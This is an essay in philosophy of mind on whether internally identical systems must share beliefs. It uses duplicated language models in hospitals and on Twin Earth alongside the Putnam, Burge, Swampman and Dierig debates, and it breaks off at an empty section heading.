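# Individualism about belief and the psychological explanation of AI systems

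## The question, and what counts as an internal duplicate

Individualism about belief is the view that two systems that are alike on the inside must believe the same things, whatever their surroundings or history. Anti-individualists hold that a system's surroundings or history help determine what it believes, even when nothing inside it differs. The two views are also called internalism and externalism. The dispute took shape in the 1970s and concerned people. The philosopher Hilary Putnam started it with a story about a distant planet, Twin Earth, and Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, called the view he was questioning "individualistic". Both had to imagine their duplicates, but anyone who has the file for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make a duplicate by copying it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*,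 suggest that philosophers can see such systems as "thought experiments brought to life".

Suppose two hospitals in different cities run exact copies of a language model to answer questions about their records. Staff at both hospitals type in identical notes and ask the same question about the patient in bed 4. The two copies go through the same internal states and both reply that the patient is allergic to penicillin. This is true in the first hospital but false in the second, where the patient has no allergies and a clerk ticked the wrong box.

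A belief attribution is a statement that a system believes something. Must every belief attribution that is true of one copy be true of the other? One copy seems to have a true belief about a woman in one city and the other a false belief about a man somewhere else, which suggests that the answer is no. But the copies are doing exactly the same thing, and an engineer would explain both replies in the same way, which suggests that the answer is yes.

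### Belief, content and explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out the usual philosophical sense of belief, in which to believe something is to take it to be the case. This need not involve reflection. Most people believe that they have heads but rarely think about it. A belief's content is what it represents as being so, and the content makes the belief true or false. An English speaker who accepts "snow is white" and a German speaker who accepts "Schnee ist weiss" have beliefs with the same content.

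Beliefs interest psychologists because they seem to explain what people do. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich (1978) gives the example of Jones, who is watching television with a lottery ticket in his hand. When the announcer reads out a number, Jones runs to the telephone. He runs because he believes that he has won, believes that he must ring the lottery commission to collect, and wants the money. A psychological explanation, like this one, accounts for what a system does by its beliefs, its goals or other states with content.

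There is also a dispute about whether language models have beliefs at all. Millière and Buckner describe views ranging from the claim that the question is a category mistake to the claim that a model's coherent behaviour is reason enough to credit it with beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to proceed without settling this by speaking of "generalized propositional attitudes", states that have content and help explain behaviour but need not belong to a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. The question about the two hospitals also arises for these states, so a reader who objects to the word "belief" can substitute "model of the world".

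### What is inside a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network: layers of simple units, with connections between them that each carry a number, the weight. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, and layer after layer revises these lists in the light of the other tokens. The numbers that arise along the way are the activations. What comes out at the end is a probability for every token that might come next,

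P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

In Millière and Buckner's example, "be" might get the highest probability after "To be or not to". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

Developers arrive at the weights by training. In the first stage an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, and adjusts the weights little by little so that the network predicts each next token better. In a later stage developers train the network further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. In ordinary use the weights then stay put, while the activations change with every token. The text that a user or a developer gives the model is the prompt. If W stands for the weights and t for the text so far, the activations are a function of the two:

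A = f(W, t).

(Chips can differ slightly in how they round numbers. The hospitals' machines match in this too.)

Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call such a standing belief dispositional, and they call a judgement that someone is making at this moment occurrent. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the weights would encode the dispositional attitudes and the activations the occurrent ones. If he is right, whatever amounts to a belief that penicillin is an antibiotic was in the weights of both hospital copies before anyone typed anything, while whatever amounts to a belief about bed 4 exists only in the activations and will be gone when the conversation closes.

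### The claim as a formula

Let I(x) be the internal state of a system x, and B(x) the set of its beliefs. An individualist about belief holds that, for any possible systems x and y,

if I(x) = I(y), then B(x) = B(y).

Philosophers call this a supervenience claim. Beliefs supervene on internal states if no two systems could have the same internal states but different beliefs. For a language model, I(x) is the pair (W, A).

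The formula covers possible systems, so one coherent case of duplicates with different beliefs would refute it, even if the hospitals don't exist. It also allows surroundings to influence belief by changing what is inside the system. If the clerk in the second hospital had ticked the right box, the notes would have been different, and so would the activations and perhaps the belief. Individualists accept this, but they deny that surroundings can make a difference to belief without making a difference inside the system. *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011), a university handout, quotes Burge's later definition of individualism, on which mental kinds are "constitutively independent of any relation to a wider reality". The word "constitutively" distinguishes what makes a state the belief that it is from what causes the state.

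Anti-individualists reject the formula, but they need not think that every belief depends on the believer's surroundings. They might grant that all duplicates agree about whether seven is prime, and insist only that duplicates can disagree about bed 4. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, externalism is more popular than internalism among philosophers.

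Comparing the two copies will not show whether they differ in belief. They have the same weights and activations, so they give every possible next token the same probability. An examiner who asked both the same questions would find no difference in how they were disposed to answer, even if they differed in belief. Asking them different questions would change their activations, so they would no longer be duplicates. Having real duplicates makes the case easier to describe, but the argument still has to rest on something other than comparing them.

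### Beliefs, and the states a science should use

In writing about psychology, "individualism" often means something slightly different, a claim about explanation. Stich calls it the principle of psychological autonomy. Imagine a replica of a person, atom for atom. The only properties that may figure in a theory explaining behaviour, according to the principle, are those that the person shares with the replica. Let E(x) be the set of psychological states that such a theory would ascribe to x. Then

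if I(x) = I(y), then E(x) = E(y).

Wilson (1992) likewise treats individualism as a constraint on how a scientific psychology may sort mental states into kinds. Frances Egan's *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* defines the opposing camps in the same terms. It places Jerry Fodor, Ned Block and Gabriel Segal on the individualist side, and Burge, Ruth Millikan and Christopher Peacocke among their opponents. Individualists in this sense hold that internal duplicates must share all the psychological states that explain behaviour, while anti-individualists hold that surroundings or history help fix some of those states.

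One can accept the claim about explanation and reject the claim about belief. Stich says he remembers tasting a 1962 Château d'Yquem. A replica of him made a moment ago would say the same, but its belief would be false because it has never tasted anything, while Stich's is true. Stich takes it to be part of the everyday notion of belief that if one person's belief is true and another's is false, they are not the same belief. So replicas can differ in what they believe. Anyone who also keeps the autonomy principle must then conclude that a great many beliefs, described in the everyday way, have no place in a science of behaviour.

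Someone could also disagree with Stich about psychology while holding that duplicates share every belief. Stich calls knowing a "hybrid" property, a psychological state plus some fact about the world, and thinks psychology can do without it. Someone else might want a psychology that explains behaviour by what systems know, and duplicates can differ in that even if they share every belief. The first hospital's copy may count as knowing that the patient is allergic, while the second's cannot, because its belief is false.

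What ties the two formulas together is the assumption that beliefs are among the states that explain behaviour. Grant it, and the claim about explanation implies the claim about belief. So these three statements cannot all be true:

- Internal duplicates can differ in what they believe.
- What a system believes is part of a scientific explanation of what it does.
- Only states that internal duplicates share belong in such an explanation.

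An individualist about belief denies that internal duplicates can differ in their beliefs. Stich's argument challenges the explanatory role of belief. Burge rejects restricting psychology to the states that duplicates share. On his view, as Egan describes it in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, features of the environment can matter to psychology even when a person's internal physical states do not reflect them. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, Egan also observes that individualism is a thesis about how to sort states and does not address their contents. A scientist could sort states by what goes on inside and still describe them by what they are about in the world.

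### Same weights, same activations, same past

"Internally identical" can mean several things when the system is a language model. When a company serves one model to thousands of users, their conversations run on the same weights but have different activations. If Chalmers is right about where the attitudes are, an individualist has to say that these conversations share their dispositional beliefs, but they may differ in their occurrent ones. One conversation may involve a belief about a patient that another lacks, and this is consistent with individualism.

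The hospital copies match in weights and in activations. They are internal duplicates in the full sense, for as long as the text in front of them stays the same. (If the program picks tokens partly by chance, the draws have to come out alike as well.)

Two systems can also have the same internal properties but different pasts. Stich's principle covers this case, since he restricts explanatory psychology to the *current* internal properties of an organism and notes that a replica could arise by accident. Ordinary copies of a model don't illustrate the case, because they share the same training. But the training algorithm receives only strings of characters. If writers in another world had produced the same strings while talking about other things, the same training procedure, from the same starting point, would have produced the same weights. Nobody has such a pair of models. Still, many of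 the reasons for doubting individualism concern the past, so it helps to distinguish the training context (the world, the writers and the selection process that produced a model's training text and weights) from the deployment context (the surroundings in which the trained model is running, whether or not its input reveals them).

The two hospital copies have the same training context but different deployment contexts. An anti-individualist who thinks only history matters could therefore agree with the individualist that the copies believe the same things, so the hospital case alone would not rule out that version of anti-individualism.

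### Are the tools and the memory inside?

Many AI systems now in use include more than a neural network. Millière and Buckner describe "agents" as modular systems in which a language model works with external tools and databases. Which of these parts count as internal to the system?

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the network from the larger system that contains it. On his view, nothing counts as having beliefs about the world unless it can revise them in the light of evidence from that world, and the network alone is a sequence predictor with no access to such evidence. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives a reason to draw the boundary further out. It describes the beliefs of language agents as sentences in natural language, and states that their language of thought "is English". If an agent keeps its beliefs as sentences in a memory file, a boundary that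 excludes the file would also exclude the beliefs.

Suppose each hospital's system has such a file, and the files differ in one line that neither copy has read yet. If we draw the boundary around the network, the copies are duplicates and the unread line is part of their surroundings. If we draw it around the whole agent, they are not duplicates, so any difference in belief doesn't count against individualism. Once the program loads the line, it enters the prompt and changes the activations, so the choice of boundary no longer matters for this line. An individualist may draw the boundary in either place but has to draw it before looking at the cases. Someone who moved it outwards after every awkward example would eventually count the patient in bed 4 as part of the system, and nothing could refute their formula.

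A sensible rule is to treat the network as the system unless the beliefs in question are an agent's. The system then includes the agent's stored memory, but not the web pages, records and patients that its tools can reach.

### Three things called context

The word "context" is confusing because it can mean a system's surroundings and history, the prompt, or the situation of whoever is ascribing the belief. The dispute between individualists and their opponents is about surroundings and history, with the internal state held fixed.

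Changing the prompt, by contrast, changes the model's internal state. Suppose the staff at the first hospital add the line "Allergy entered in error" to the notes, and the model now replies that the patient can have penicillin. The weights are the same, but the new text changed the activations. In the notation above, t became t′, so f(W, t) became f(W, t′), and I(x) before the change is not equal to I(x) after it. The formula applies only to systems that match internally, so a model that answers differently under a new prompt is no more a counterexample to individualism than a person who changes her mind after reading a letter.

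The same holds where the new prompt adds no information and only rephrases the question. Models often change their answers when a question is rephrased, which bears on whether they have stable beliefs at all. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether internal representations that fail to guide behaviour stably across prompts can count as beliefs. Chalmers interprets such cases as different judgements at different times, with no stable underlying belief, and compares them to cases where people half believe something. Either way, the model's internal states differ when its answers do.

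The ascriber's situation can change while the model stays the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother may tell her husband that their son finds "the new Mexican teacher" too strict, although the boy has no idea where the teacher comes from. Similarly, a nurse might say that the model thinks Mrs Ahmed is allergic, when the notes give only a bed number. That report is fine for a colleague who knows who is in bed 4, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know what was in the model's input. The copy and its hospital are the same in both conversations, so a shift of this kind is not by itself evidence that surroundings fix belief.

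With the internal state held fixed and these other sorts of context set aside, four positions remain to be tested:

- Individualists hold that the two hospital copies share every psychological state that explains what they do, beliefs included if beliefs explain anything.
- Anti-individualists hold that surroundings or history help fix some of those states, so that internal duplicates can differ in them.
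- Defenders of a two-part view give a belief both a narrow content, which internal duplicates are bound to share, and a wide content, which depends partly on surroundings or history.
- Others would explain the replies without content, by the algorithm and the numbers alone, and would not need to decide what either copy believes.

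## Thought experiments about duplicates

The two hospital copies apply the same content, that the patient in bed 4 is allergic to penicillin, to different people, so one is right and the other is wrong. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, gives a similar human case. Alfred looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If someone had replaced it with a rotten apple that looked the same, Alfred would have been wrong, though nothing inside him would have been different. Even Burge grants that Alfred's state of mind would be the same either way. An anti-individualist therefore needs duplicates whose beliefs differ in content. Philosophers have tried to construct them by varying the substances in a thinker's surroundings, the language of the people around him, or his past.

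### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, was writing about words. The traditional theory of meaning, as he describes it, makes two assumptions. One is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Putnam takes "psychological state" in a narrow sense, in which being in the state does not require anyone or anything else to exist. (Ordinary jealousy doesn't qualify, since a man who is jealous of a rival must have a rival.) Together the assumptions imply that two speakers in the same narrow state use a word for the same things. If N(x) is a speaker's narrow state and Ext(w, x) is the extension of the word w as x uses it, then

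if N(x) = N(y), then Ext(w, x) = Ext(w, y).

Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet very like ours, where people even speak English. The liquid in its rivers and seas tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. Putnam imagines Oscar₁ on Earth and his counterpart Oscar₂ on Twin Earth in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. The two men match in appearance, feelings, thoughts and inner monologue, and only the liquid around them differs. Putnam asks us to judge that Oscar₁'s word "water" was true of H₂O and Oscar₂'s was true of XYZ, although their scientists would have needed about fifty years to find this out. If that is right, the formula above is false.

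Putnam argues that the English word "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, rather than being narrowed later by chemists, because of how people introduce such words. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that other things are water if they are the same liquid as this. She also assumes that the glass holds what her neighbours usually call water, and would take the definition back if it turned out to hold gin. It can take any amount of investigation to settle whether two samples are the same liquid. So an English speaker of 1750 who called a bottle of XYZ "water" would have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

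Putnam then changes the story to include experts. Twin Earth's pots and pans are now molybdenum, and the words "aluminium" and "molybdenum" are swapped. A metallurgist from either planet could tell the metals apart, but neither Oscar can. Putnam also says he can't tell an elm from a beech, although his word "elm" is true only of elms. He attributes this to a "division of linguistic labor". Most people who talk about gold rings can't test one, and they rely on people who can. In these examples experts help determine what speakers' words are true of, whereas in 1750 there were no experts to rely on.

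### From words to beliefs

Putnam accepted that the two Oscars could have the same thoughts. Colin McGinn objected in 1977 that Putnam's conclusion about their words should apply to their beliefs too. According to Burge, though, McGinn argued only that the beliefs are about different liquids, which makes the case like that of Alfred and his two apples.

Burge wants to show that the contents differ. In his version chemists on each planet already know what their liquid is, but the news has not reached Adam on Earth or his counterpart on Twin Earth. Each says that he hopes there is some water within twenty miles. Adam hopes for water. His counterpart has never come across water and hopes for something else, which Burge calls "twater". (Human bodies contain water, so these two could not match molecule for molecule. Burge's remedy is to switch to something like aluminium, which Adam need not swallow.)

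The argument depends on which words in a belief attribution indicate how a person thinks. Al may believe that many masts contain aluminium without believing that they contain the thirteenth element in the periodic table, although these are the same metal. Philosophers say that a word occurs obliquely when replacing it with another term for the same thing can make the attribution false. Such a word indicates both what the person is thinking about and how they think about it. "Water" occurs obliquely in "Adam hopes that there is some water nearby", and we cannot use that word to describe what his counterpart hopes.

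Burge gives two reasons why we can't attribute beliefs about water to Adam's counterpart. First, the counterpart has never come across water or met anyone who has, and no word in his language translates as "water", so it would be a mystery how he acquired the concept. Second, if he were thinking about water, a great many of his everyday beliefs would be false, such as the belief that the stuff in his glass is water. Burge sees no reason to count the counterpart's beliefs false and Adam's true, when both men learned from their surroundings in the same way and cope with them equally well.

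The difference arises even when neither man is pointing at a particular sample. Suppose someone tells both men "Water lacks oxygen", and both believe it. Adam's belief is false, but his counterpart's is true if XYZ contains no oxygen.

### Why "here" gives a weaker result

Putnam's description of "water" would have undermined this extension to belief. He held that such words have "an unnoticed indexical component", so that water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around here. An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "now", whose extension depends on who uses it, where and when. If Putnam and a duplicate on Twin Earth each think "I have a headache", each is thinking about himself, but it doesn't follow that they have different concepts of themselves. An individualist can accept this, because the duplicates share a content and their different locations determine what each thought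 is about. If "water" worked like "here", the same would be true of Adam and his counterpart.

Burge tests the comparison between "water" and indexicals such as "here" by imagining that Adam travels to Twin Earth. Still speaking English, Adam says that there is water in a stream there. If "water" meant the liquid around here, he would be right, because "here" would now refer to Twin Earth. But he is wrong, since on Putnam's own account there is no water on Twin Earth. So "water", unlike "here", keeps the same extension when the speaker travels. Burge accepts that people may have introduced the word by pointing and saying "this", but using an indexical to explain a word doesn't make that word indexical.

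"Bed 4" behaves like "here", and for that reason the hospital case gives only the weaker result.

### The arthritis case

The example in *Individualism and the mental* keeps the physical world the same and changes the language. Burge presents it in three steps. In the first, a man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

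Next, imagine that the man had lived in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply the word "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh. From birth until he first reports his fear to the doctor, the same things happen in his body. He has the same pains, hears the same words and is disposed to agree with the same sentences.

In the third step, Burge interprets this imagined life. In that community "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. He therefore has no belief that he has arthritis in his thigh, but a belief with a different content. Nothing about his body or his experience accounts for the difference, so Burge attributes it to the social environment.

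The word "arthritis" is no more indexical than "water". By Burge's reasoning about travellers, a patient who flew from our community to the other one would still be wrong to say he had arthritis in his thigh. The case also applies to more kinds of words than Twin Earth, which works best for natural kinds such as liquids, metals and trees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge thinks he could have used a colour adjective, a verb or the name of an artefact instead of "arthritis".

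Critics reject the first step. Burge describes the man as believing something false about *arthritis*. Kent Bach, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thinks that the man's odd inferences are evidence that he has some other notion, presumably one that includes thighs. Then he has the same notion in both communities. Burge himself allows that someone who only partly understands a word also has another content that captures his understanding, and it is fair to ask why we need the arthritis belief as well. The way the man takes the correction is some reason. If he had simply meant a disease of joints and thighs, he could have told the doctor that they were using the word differently, but he changes his mind. People do sometimes adopt an expert's vocabulary without conceding that they were wrong, so this is not decisive. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, reports that most philosophers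 in the debate think the case relies on dubious intuitions. (The next section considers surveys of such judgements.)

### Swampman

Donald Davidson published the Swampman story in 1987, in *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Ruth Millikan's *On Swampkinds* quotes the main passage. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. It has the same body, house and friends as Davidson, and the people around it speak the same language, but its past is different.

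Davidson claims that the replica can't recognise his friends, because it has never met them. He also does not see how it can be said to mean anything by its sounds, "nor to have any thoughts". An individualist can accept the first claim. Recognising a friend requires a past meeting, just as remembering a wine requires having tasted it, and Stich was already willing to leave such states out of his psychology. The second claim, if true, would refute individualism about belief, because Davidson had thoughts and his replica has none. According to the encyclopedia, Davidson's reason is that the simplest words get their meaning from the objects and circumstances present when people learned them, and the replica never learned any words.

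This conclusion is more drastic than any drawn from Twin Earth, where Adam's counterpart still has beliefs of his own, and many find it hard to accept. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls philosophers who judge that such a replica would have states with content "Swampman intuitionists". Some philosophers also use the story as an objection to theories that derive content from evolutionary or training history. One can think that the past helps settle whether a thought is about water or twater and still think that a creature without a past could have some thoughts.

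### Is XYZ water?

All versions of Twin Earth assume that XYZ isn't water. An internalist can say that visitors from Earth would have discovered a new kind of water, as chemists did with heavy water. Cohen (2008) answers in his lecture notes that heavy water was in our own pools all along, at about one part in 6,500, while XYZ is just another liquid with similar superficial properties. Burge adds that anyone who calls XYZ water will also have to call lookalikes of aluminium and helium "aluminium" and "helium".

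Eddy Zemach's objection, which the encyclopedia reports, is harder to answer. He doubts that people who pointed at rivers before modern chemistry could have singled out H₂O, and thinks Putnam simply stipulated that they had. Putnam's later remarks make his claim look even less like a discovery. Putnam (1982) writes in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* that he would sometimes treat the Twin Earth word as the same word as ours and sometimes as different in meaning, depending on why he was translating.

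Dierig grants that XYZ isn't water but thinks that Burge's arguments fail anyway. It may be true that the counterpart has never met water and has no word for it. To conclude that he could not have acquired the concept, Burge needs a theory of how people acquire concepts, and he doesn't defend one. As for truth, being successful doesn't require being right. Suppose that Oscar, Dierig's man on Earth, believes that there is water within a kilometre, and what is really there is XYZ. His belief is false, but he can drink the stuff and be none the worse. So equal success doesn't show that Oscar's beliefs and his twin's are equally true. (Burge also said that the men *acquired* their beliefs in parallel ways, and Dierig's example doesn't touch that.)

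Dierig then offers an argument of his own, using a principle from Saul Kripke:

1. If a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to the translation of a sentence into his language, he believes what the sentence says.
2. A correct translation never turns a true sentence into a false one.
3. Oscar's twin assents to "There is water within one kilometre". In his language this is true, because his word "water" refers to XYZ.
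4. The same words in English are false of his surroundings, because XYZ isn't water.
5. So the English sentence doesn't translate his, and his assent gives us no ground for saying that he believes there is water nearby.
6. "There is twater within one kilometre" does translate it, so he believes that there is twater nearby.

(Dierig measures the kilometre from a named landmark, to keep "here" out of the example.)

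The duplicates' beliefs would match again if the twin also believed that there is water nearby and Oscar also had a belief about twater, though neither could express the extra belief. Dierig sees no good reason to ascribe these extra beliefs, and thinks that without one we should ascribe fewer. An individualist might argue that Oscar has both beliefs because he would associate the same images and the same ways of recognising the liquid with both concepts. But many people associate the same images with elms as with beeches. On that principle, someone who takes a tree to be an elm would also believe that it is a beech, even though he knows that elms and beeches are different trees.

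Dierig's argument improves on Burge's because it needs no theory of concept acquisition. It still relies on four assumptions that Dierig says he does not defend: that XYZ isn't water, that causal chains determine what "water" refers to, and two principles about assent and translation. Gabriel Segal, an internalist, objects to Twin Earth arguments partly because they assume the causal theory of reference, and Dierig's argument gives him no new reason to accept that theory.

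Brian Loar would accept the two belief attributions but deny that they report different contents. In his example, which Dierig retells, a Frenchman called Pierre agrees that "Londres est jolie". He later moves to the centre of London, without realising that it is the same city, and agrees in English that London is pretty. Each of these beliefs makes "Pierre believes that London is pretty" true, but Loar thinks that they have different contents. If the same sentence can report two contents, then perhaps attributions that use "water" and "twater" can report the same one.

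Dierig replies that when we deny that the twin believes there is water nearby, we deny that he has any of the contents those words could report. He concedes that denials about Pierre may work differently, and says that if this is implausible, the fault lies with Loar's framework. This reply seems too quick, because Loar's point is that belief attributions are a poor guide to psychological content, and more facts about how attributions work won't refute that.

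### Two models trained on identical text

Twin Earth has a version for language models. Engineers on both planets build networks with the same architecture and draw the same starting weights from the same random seed. They train them on texts that match character for character, in the same order and with the same arithmetic. If T is the training procedure, a the architecture, s the seed and D the text, then

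W(Earth) = T(a, s, D) = W(Twin Earth).

Writers on Earth produced the training text D while talking about H₂O, and writers on Twin Earth produced the same text while talking about XYZ. The difference between the liquids can affect a model's weights only by affecting the text.

This is why D must contain no chemistry that distinguishes the liquids. If one text has "water is H₂O" where the other has "water is XYZ", the models' weights will almost certainly differ, so the models won't be internal duplicates and an individualist can allow them different beliefs. Removing the formulas isn't enough, because a description of what an electric current does to the liquid could also reveal the difference. Leaving "water is H₂O" in both texts would cause a different problem. If the chemical terms mean the same on both planets, both models will contain a description that fits only Earth's liquid. An individualist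 could then say that this shared description determines what both models' beliefs are about.

Engineers on Earth and Twin Earth could train their models only on text from before 1750, as in Putnam's story. Or they could use modern text with the chemistry removed, which is closer to Burge's, since each planet would have chemists whose knowledge had not reached the model. Real training text is full of chemistry, so today's models don't exactly fit either version of the "water" example.

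Both models answer "water" when asked what the sea is full of, but it is unclear whether one means water and the other twater, since neither has touched either liquid. Burge's account may apply, because he holds that people can acquire the concept through contact with others who have encountered water, and reading what those people wrote might be enough contact. It is less clear that Davidson would agree, because a network trained only on text has never been in the presence of a river, and by his standard it may be closer to the Swampman than to Adam. Dierig's argument requires a normal speaker who assents sincerely, and whether a language model is one is disputed. The argument about acquiring concepts therefore carries over most easily, though Dierig considers it incomplete.

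Suppose it does carry over, and the Earth model's word "water" is about H₂O. The model was both trained and deployed on Earth, so the example doesn't show which context matters. To separate the two, we can move the Earth model's file to Twin Earth and run it beside the model that engineers trained there. A user asks each model what is in the river outside, and both reply "water".

The Earth copy is wrong, like Adam when he gets off his spaceship, if the training context fixes what "water" is about, and right if the deployment context does. Burge's reasons favour the training context, because everything the copy has learned about the liquid came from people who drank H₂O. But "the river outside" picks out a river on Twin Earth for both copies, just as "bed 4" picks out whoever is in the bed. So in a single answer, the deployment context could settle which river the copy is talking about while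 the training context settles which liquid it says is there.

The user will read "water" as a word of her own language and get a true and useful answer from both machines. Her reading doesn't settle whether the deployment context determines what "water" means in their answers, because a human visitor's hosts would understand him in the same way, and Burge still thinks the visitor is mistaken.

A person's mistake might not last. The encyclopedia reports Burge's view that the contents of someone's thoughts would not usually change as soon as he moved between the planets, but could change gradually. A person who stays on Twin Earth drinks the liquid, remembers it and learns from the people there. A model with fixed weights retains nothing after a conversation ends, so it is hard to see why a long stay on Twin Earth would affect it differently from a short one.

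Copying also creates a puzzle that doesn't arise for Adam. The two files on the Twin Earth computer are identical, so a technician might delete either the Earth file or the Twin Earth file to save space and run both services from the other. If the training context matters, her choice determines whether the answers about the river are true, although nobody could find this out by examining the remaining file. An anti-individualist can accept this, since a banknote's history can make it genuine or forged even if no test reveals which, but it is still odd for the truth of the answers to depend on which of two identical files she deleted.

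### Ascribing a belief and explaining with it

People who share the judgements about Adam and the arthritis patient have a reason to ascribe different beliefs to internal duplicates. That does not settle whether the difference in belief explains anything the duplicates do. Burge connects attribution with explanation by pointing out that we explain people's actions with the same words that occur obliquely in belief attributions. Adam takes a bucket to the river because he believes that there is water in it, and his counterpart takes one because he believes that there is twater. These explanations contain different words, but the men walk the same way and carry the same sort of bucket, so the difference between "water" and "twater" might explain nothing about what they do.

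In *Les experiences de Burge et les contenus de pensee*, Seymour (1992) follows Loar in arguing that the arthritis case affects how we attribute attitudes but has no bearing on contents as cognitive psychology distinguishes them. Henry Jackman thinks that an individualist about ascription has to say our ordinary practice gets the arthritis patient wrong, but that it is far less clear whether an individualist about method in psychology does.

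Burge thinks the difference matters to psychology. Adam and his counterpart behave in the same way only if we describe their behaviour as bodily movement, since one fetches water and the other fetches twater. Burge doubts that this is the similarity psychology should capture. He also points to evolutionary biology as a respectable science that isn't individualistic, and holds that we ascribe beliefs partly to assess whether people are right. He allows that some useful kind of psychology might explain individuals only by what is inside them.

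The two copies on Twin Earth raise the same disagreement. To find out why both copies printed "water", an engineer can trace the word through the same weights and activations without asking which liquid it refers to in either case. Anyone checking whether the Earth copy made a mistake about the river does need to know which liquid its word refers to. Individualists and their opponents can accept both inquiries and still disagree about whether the second explains anything the copy did.

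## How people ascribe beliefs

The arguments about Adam, the arthritis patient and the Swampman all start from a judgement about what somebody believes. Burge and Dierig give reasons for their judgements, but each eventually needs the reader to agree, for instance, that a visitor from Earth who calls XYZ "water" has made a mistake. A reader who disagrees can reject the argument at that point. So it matters how widely people share these judgements, and whether the judgements are good evidence about belief.

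### Who shares the judgements

Most professional philosophers agree with Burge, at least on the general issue. *Survey Results*, from the online philosophy index PhilPapers, records the views of 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited to take part in 2020. Among the 1,514 who answered the question "Mental content: internalism or externalism?", 58% accepted or leaned towards externalism and 26% internalism. (Respondents could pick both. Counting only those who picked a single answer, the figures are 54% and 22%.) The other 271 skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough to answer. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to respond than other philosophers, which may have shifted the totals.

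These figures are hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* defines externalism as the view that *certain* types of mental state require the right relation to the environment. By this definition, a philosopher who thinks that duplicates differ only in beliefs involving words like "water" is an externalist. So was Stich in 1978, when he thought that replicas could differ in belief but wanted psychology to ignore the difference. Besides, philosophers learn this topic from Putnam's and Burge's stories, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence that the stories are right.

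People outside philosophy may judge Twin Earth cases differently from philosophers. Gabriel Segal complains that Putnam and Kripke wrongly assume that everyone shares their intuitions, and he cites evidence that Maya people vary in their answers to Twin Earth-style questions. Slezak (2011), in *Philosophers, three year olds & autistics*, thinks this misses the main problem, because even if all the Maya agreed with Putnam, that would hardly establish his claims. Stich, in *Replies to Critics*, has come to share the worry about whose intuitions count. In his early work, he relied on what he, a few colleagues and some graduate students would say about imagined cases.

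Noam Chomsky doubts that anyone can have intuitions about a word's extension, since "extension" is a technical term and means whatever its inventors say it means. An experimenter could avoid this problem by describing two liquids, one with the chemistry of water but a different look and taste, and the other with the look and taste of water but a different chemistry, and asking people which is water. If people went by the chemistry, that would support Putnam's judgement about the word. If they went by appearance, or answered differently for different purposes, his judgement about the speakers of 1750 would look more like a choice between two uses of "water". Neither result would settle what Adam's counterpart believes, because getting from the word to the belief takes a further argument like Burge's or Dierig's.

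### The storyteller's advantage

Slezak traces the appeal of externalism to a mistake that young children make. Psychologists test children's grasp of belief with a story in which one person puts an object away and leaves the room, and another person moves it while he is gone. They ask the child where the first person thinks the object is. Three-year-olds tend to name its actual location, and so do autistic people in the research Slezak relies on.

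Slezak thinks philosophers do something similar when they read about Twin Earth. They are like readers of a Superman story, who know that Clark Kent is Superman although Lois Lane doesn't. Putnam has told them that one liquid is H₂O and the other XYZ, and they let this knowledge, which neither Oscar has, influence what they say the Oscars believe. Slezak thinks Putnam reveals this when he concedes that it can take any amount of investigation to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. It would follow that the Oscars might understand "water" differently even if nobody ever found out that the liquids were different.

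Slezak also compares Twin Earth to the case of a man who believes that there is a sheep in the paddock. There is one, but he hasn't seen it. If a farmer leads it away, the man's belief becomes false, though nothing in his head has changed. But as with Alfred and his apple, this changes the belief's truth but not its content. Burge gives other reasons for thinking that Adam's beliefs differ in content from his counterpart's.

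The comparison with children is also imperfect. A child who fails the test credits the character with knowledge he lacks, and so wrongly expects him to look where the object really is. Burge doesn't credit Adam with any knowledge of chemistry. He says that Adam believes there is water nearby, not that Adam believes there is H₂O nearby, and he expects Adam and his counterpart to move their bodies in the same way. We need to know something about the liquids to see that the two beliefs differ, but they would differ even if nobody knew, just as a boy would be his father's son even if nobody knew who his father was.

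Slezak says he is not defending internalism directly. If he is right about where externalist intuitions come from, we should trust them less, but externalism could still be true. His distinction between a thought and its ascription, which he takes from Michael Devitt, is more useful. Our judgements about when to say that a man "believes there is water nearby" are evidence about how we use those words. Whether they are also evidence about his mind depends on what we are saying about him when we use them.

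### Comparing other people with ourselves

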